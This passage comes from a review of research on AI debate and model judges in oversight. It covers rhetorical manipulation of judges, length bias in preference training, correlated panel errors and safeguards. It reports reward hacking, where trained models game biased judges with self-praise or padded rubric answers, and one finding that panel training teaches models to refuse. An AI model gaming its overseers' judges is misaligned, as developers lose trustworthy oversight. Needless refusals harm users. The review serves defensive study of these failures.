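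Both debaters took the same number of turns, but their arguments could still differ in length. The judge also read arguments from two models in a debate but only one in a consultancy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing the other side from the effect of reading more evidence.

Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges and gave some of them personas, with the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. Judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for people. These final accuracies don't show how much the debates contributed. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about the climate, to see whether the approach worked beyond Covid.

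### Speaking last and believing what you say

If lying is difficult, it should matter whether a debater believes its answer, not just whether the answer is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models each question several times in different words to identify their stable views. The models then debated in turns of about 200 words, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

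Models won more often when they defended the view they had given beforehand. This fits the hope that debate helps a judge find the truth, but the judge was also a model and may have shared the debaters' moral views and favoured those views whoever defended them. Zahraei and colleagues found that model judges often give higher marks to conclusions they already accept.

Models won more debates when they argued for their own view, but GPT-5 tended to rate their individual arguments against that view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. It compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for each side. Different models judged the debates and the individual arguments, which may account for some of the difference.

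Carro and colleagues also compared two ways of taking turns. In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's argument for the current round, while in a sequential debate the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument and has the last word. The judge significantly favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. Word limits can't correct for this, because the advantage comes from being able to respond to the first speaker's latest argument.

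Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats. The findings are compatible, because if the debater arguing for the truth speaks second in half the debates, a preference for the second speaker makes the judge more accurate in those debates and less accurate in the rest. Average accuracy may then hardly change.

### Can style win a debate?

All these experiments let the debaters argue however they liked. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage. Two models argued over who had committed the crime in a short detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, greater length, or anchoring, which means presenting one early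 point as the standard for judging everything else. The side using the technique was right in some debates and wrong in others.

Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points. None of these estimates was statistically significant alone, and the experiment was too small to show whether any technique worked better than another.

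Length had the largest estimate, but the extra length came from a second relevant reason with its own supporting facts, which a good judge should take into account. Some or all of that shift may therefore have been justified. The other three techniques kept the planned points the same, although the wording could still differ in length. Liu and colleagues did not test repetition separately, though anchoring comes closest, since the speaker returned to its first point in the rebuttal. They varied the number of points only by adding one reason, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a debater can win by quantity alone.

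It also doesn't measure how susceptible model judges are. Six models read the debates beforehand, but only to help the researchers select the material. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This selection guarantees an apparent effect in models, and it may have made the effect in people larger than it would be with ordinary rhetoric.

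People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four mystery stories, and the true side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier.

Recognising the technique seemed to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The difference may be due to the kind of people they were rather than their focus on evidence, but it fits Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did best when the debaters could only quote.

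## What does this mean for oversight that relies on model judges?

Developers use model judges to supervise other AI systems when people can't check every output. A judge's score can serve as the reward in training, so the trained model becomes more likely to write whatever the judge scores highly. A judge can also review another system's work, such as a program or a research report, and the prompt often includes that system's argument for its work. In a debate, the judge reads arguments from each side. In any of these roles, a developer can replace a single judge with a panel and take a majority vote.

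A judge that slightly overvalues volume will make occasional mistakes on text written without the judge in mind. In oversight, however, developers often train a model on the judge's scores or keep only the outputs the judge rates highest. Both practices select for volume, so a small bias in the judge can become a large bias in the outputs.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

Suppose a judge raises its log-odds for a claim by 0.3 for each weak argument in favor, when the arguments are independent and each should raise them by only 0.05. The table shows the judge's final probability for the claim if it starts at 50%.

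| Weak arguments | Judge's probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 51% |
| 5 | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 95% | 62% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 73% |

After one argument, the judge's estimate is 6 percentage points too high, an error a developer could easily miss in a test. After ten arguments, it is 33 points too high, although the bias per argument is the same.

One strong argument with a Bayes factor of 20 also adds 3.0 in log-odds, so this judge treats ten weak arguments as equal to one strong one. A false claim may have no strong argument in its favour, but a language model can write ten weak ones for almost any claim. If a developer has a model write many drafts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the developer will tend to keep drafts with more weak arguments. Training repeats this selection, so such drafts become more common with each round.

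*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Many flaws in a judge do no harm because the model almost never writes answers that exploit them. Of 174,760 answers that one model wrote before training, only 19 matched any of 14 families of known tricks. But a model's answers to the same question naturally vary in length and in the number of points they make, so if a judge is biased towards volume, training can reinforce it.

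The example assumes that credit keeps adding up, which isn't true of every judge. The effect of identical copies levels off, and the judges from 2026 penalised padding. A judge that penalises length too heavily would select answers that are too short.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added a known bias to a model judge to test whether training would exploit it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or answer health questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Answers earned a bonus of 0.5 if they had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words, blessings, self-praise or a set format. They also recorded the score without the bonus to see whether the answers were really improving.

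In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, training with the unbiased judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large compared with the 0.5 that an answer had to score above, without the bonus, to count as a success, so these runs don't show that a slight bias would do as much damage.

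The model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, depending on the run. It took longest in the two runs where the feature was much less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. When good answers often contain the feature, training reinforces it along with whatever makes them good. Longer answers are often better, so by this reasoning a model should easily learn to exploit a length bias, though Wang and colleagues did not test length.

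### Length in preference training

The best-documented case of this kind comes from preference training. Developers first train a reward model to score answers, using pairs of answers in which people or other raters have marked the one they prefer. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this with the now-obsolete Llama-7B on three datasets.

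To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they compared answers of about equal length from before and after training. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. The last two columns show how often simulated human raters preferred each trained model's answers to those from before preference training.

| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
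|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On two of the three datasets, most of the gain in reward disappeared when answers of equal length were compared. A reward based only on length also did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated raters were models that may themselves have favoured longer answers, so these win rates don't show how much the answers improved.

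However, length can't fully explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model to each prompt, those answers won only 48% of comparisons on general questions and 52% on conversations, even though they were longer than the answers from length-only training. The researchers suggest that, in length-only training, a penalty for straying too far from the original model discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

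Preference training can still make answers much longer, but recent work shows that it can raise scores without doing so. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward of each answer by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

where the average is over a group of answers to the same prompt. With their choice of α, 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test graded by a model, from 77.2 to 90.6, and doubled the average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the length factor, the score rose to 92.8 and the average answer was only 1,178 tokens long.

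Penalising length can also remove useful content. A training algorithm of this kind reinforces answers that score above their group's average and discourages the rest. If the score includes a length penalty, a good long answer can fall below the average, and the model then learns to avoid such answers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses quality alone to decide which answers to reinforce, then gives a bonus to the shorter ones among them. In two models, this made answers about 30% shorter than training for quality alone and kept 98% to 102% of the gain in benchmark scores. Two earlier methods, including Li and colleagues', kept 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths.

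But those gains all came from two benchmarks that GPT-4.1 judged. On IFBench, where programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, training for quality alone lowered one model's score from 53.0 to 40.1, and the shorter answers scored 39.0. Controlling length therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reward measures what the developer wants.

Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one that was either concise or padded. All five had a significant length bias. The oldest favoured padded answers, but several newer ones penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Answers doubled in length under the reward model that Li and colleagues used, which was among the newer ones, so a padding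 test in mathematics may not predict what happens when a developer trains a chatbot.

### Do more judges help?

A panel can outvote one judge's mistake only if the other judges don't make it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
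|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Above-chance agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the cause hardly matters for a panel, because the judges still vote together for the wrong answer.

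Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. This is a serious problem if the judge is meant to supervise a more capable system.

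The formula for the effective number of sources also applies to judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If judges with the same individual error rates had voted independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

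Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 when the models compared pairs of answers, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, so adding more independent judges is useful only if they are also accurate enough.

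Training a model on a panel's verdicts can also pass the judges' shared errors on to that model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and that using a panel does not prevent this.

Judges can also discuss a case before deciding. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared debate, in which a critic challenges the judge's verdict over several rounds, with a meta-judge, which reads separate verdicts from several models and gives its own. The paper tested for length bias by lengthening one of two answers without making it much better, and for bandwagon bias by adding a statement that most people preferred one of the answers. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after each change. In these results, the judge and critic were the same model, and the meta-judge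 read four verdicts.

| Judge | Change | Alone | One round of debate | Three rounds | Meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Longer answer | 72% | 64% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority opinion | 75% | 67% | 70% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Longer answer | 72% | 67% | 66% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Majority opinion | 78% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Longer answer | 75% | 69% | 70% | 77% |
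| DeepSeek-V3 | Majority opinion | 75% | 72% | 72% | 73% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias and that meta-judges largely resist it. Debate did not remove the biases, but the evidence that it amplified them is weaker than it looks, because the measure counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the longer answer or the majority. The prompt also encouraged the critic to disagree, which could make verdicts less stable even if the answers stayed the same. Consistency also fell in the other two tests, as we would expect if debate simply made the judges more erratic.

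Agreement is even less informative when the judges have all read the same text. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents sharing the same material can appear to reach a consensus that neither voting nor a judge's review reliably corrects.

### Comparing the safeguards

A developer can instead change what the judge reads or how it reaches its verdict.

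| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal word limits | One side wins by writing more | Weak arguments that fit the limit, and evidence that doesn't |
| Removing copies before judging | One source appears to be several | Disguised copies, collusion and new weak arguments |
| Scoring each claim separately | A vague overall impression decides the verdict | Too much credit for each claim, and a reward for making more claims |
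| Writing out what each source adds | The judge counts the same evidence twice | Mistaken entries, and correct ones that the verdict ignores |
| Testing on cases with known answers | Nobody knows how large the bias is | Cases unlike the real ones, and text that adapts to the judge |

Word limits work best when there are two sides. Suppose one debater has a single strong argument worth 3.0 in log-odds, and the other has ten weak ones that the judge overvalues as before. The judge gives the strong side 50%, when the correct figure is 92%. If a word limit leaves room for only three of the weak arguments, the judge gives the strong side 89%, close to the correct 95%. When a judge grades a single answer, a fixed limit can cut useful work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained to keep its answers under about 4,000 tokens scored 32.5 on a difficult mathematics competition, compared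 with 41.0 without a limit.

Removing copies reduced the number of lies that judges accepted while they still accepted nearly as many true claims, but it would not help against ten different weak arguments. It is most useful for judges that read news or search results, where one source can easily appear many times.

If a judge scores claims separately as a remedy, the total still depends on how it combines the scores. If it adds them, ten weak arguments are still worth 3.0. If it averages them, adding a weak argument to a strong one wrongly lowers the score.

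In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this safeguard in training. The judge checked each answer to a medical or scientific question against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to have met. Every criterion in their data described something an answer should include, so adding a statement could earn credit but never lose it.

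With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model increasingly learned to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. Three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or only implied the required point.

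With a more accurate judge, gpt-oss-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But when strong judges compared whole answers without the list of required points, they preferred the answers the model gave before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. A list of required points can therefore reward volume even if the judge checks each point well. Criteria that subtract credit for errors and irrelevant claims might help, but someone has to anticipate those faults.

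Asking the judge to write out what each source adds makes double counting easier to see and gives a person something specific to check. Writing down totals helped open models with coin tosses, and grouping papers by trial helped GPT-5.5 but not the smaller models. The method can't correct a judge that overrates every argument, such as one that writes "0.3" beside each of ten arguments worth 0.05. A judge may also write a correct criticism and then ignore it, as some Claude models did with impossible statistics.

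A developer can measure the bias directly on cases with known answers, by adding weak arguments, copies or padding and comparing the judge's shift in log-odds with the correct shift. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. Developers can also use such examples to train judges. Fine-tuning has reduced repetition bias in one small model, and training with a proper scoring rule has brought another's updates close to the right size.

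A judge's good test result before training can become misleading once a model adapts to that judge. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria, and only 10% of its verdicts were false acceptances. Its error rates were much higher among the credits that the model gained during training. Developers should therefore keep testing the judge on the trained model's latest answers.

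The judge that is more accurate on a test may not be the better one for training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but produced better models when used for training. It also reports that an auditing agent, which examined training logs without seeing the judge, flagged all six runs in which Wang and colleagues' model had exploited the added bias.

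### What would a judge that ignores volume miss?

A judge that ignored volume altogether might avoid all these problems, but it would also discard real corroboration. Two nearly perfect models became much less accurate on independent reports when told to count each source only once.

Requiring corroboration can be just as harmful. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a claim once two apparently separate sources had reported it. The rule accepted 80% of true claims when 20% of them had only one source, but 22% when 80% did. It also accepted 43% to 46% of the lies spread by copies, because the filter missed some of the copies.

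A developer therefore needs to test both whether a judge counts copies as extra evidence and whether it ignores extra evidence that is independent. A judge that ignores volume would pass any test in which all the added passages are copies. A better test presents the same five passages twice, with reliable information that they are copies the first time and independent the second. A good judge should treat them as a single passage in the first case and add up their evidence in the second.
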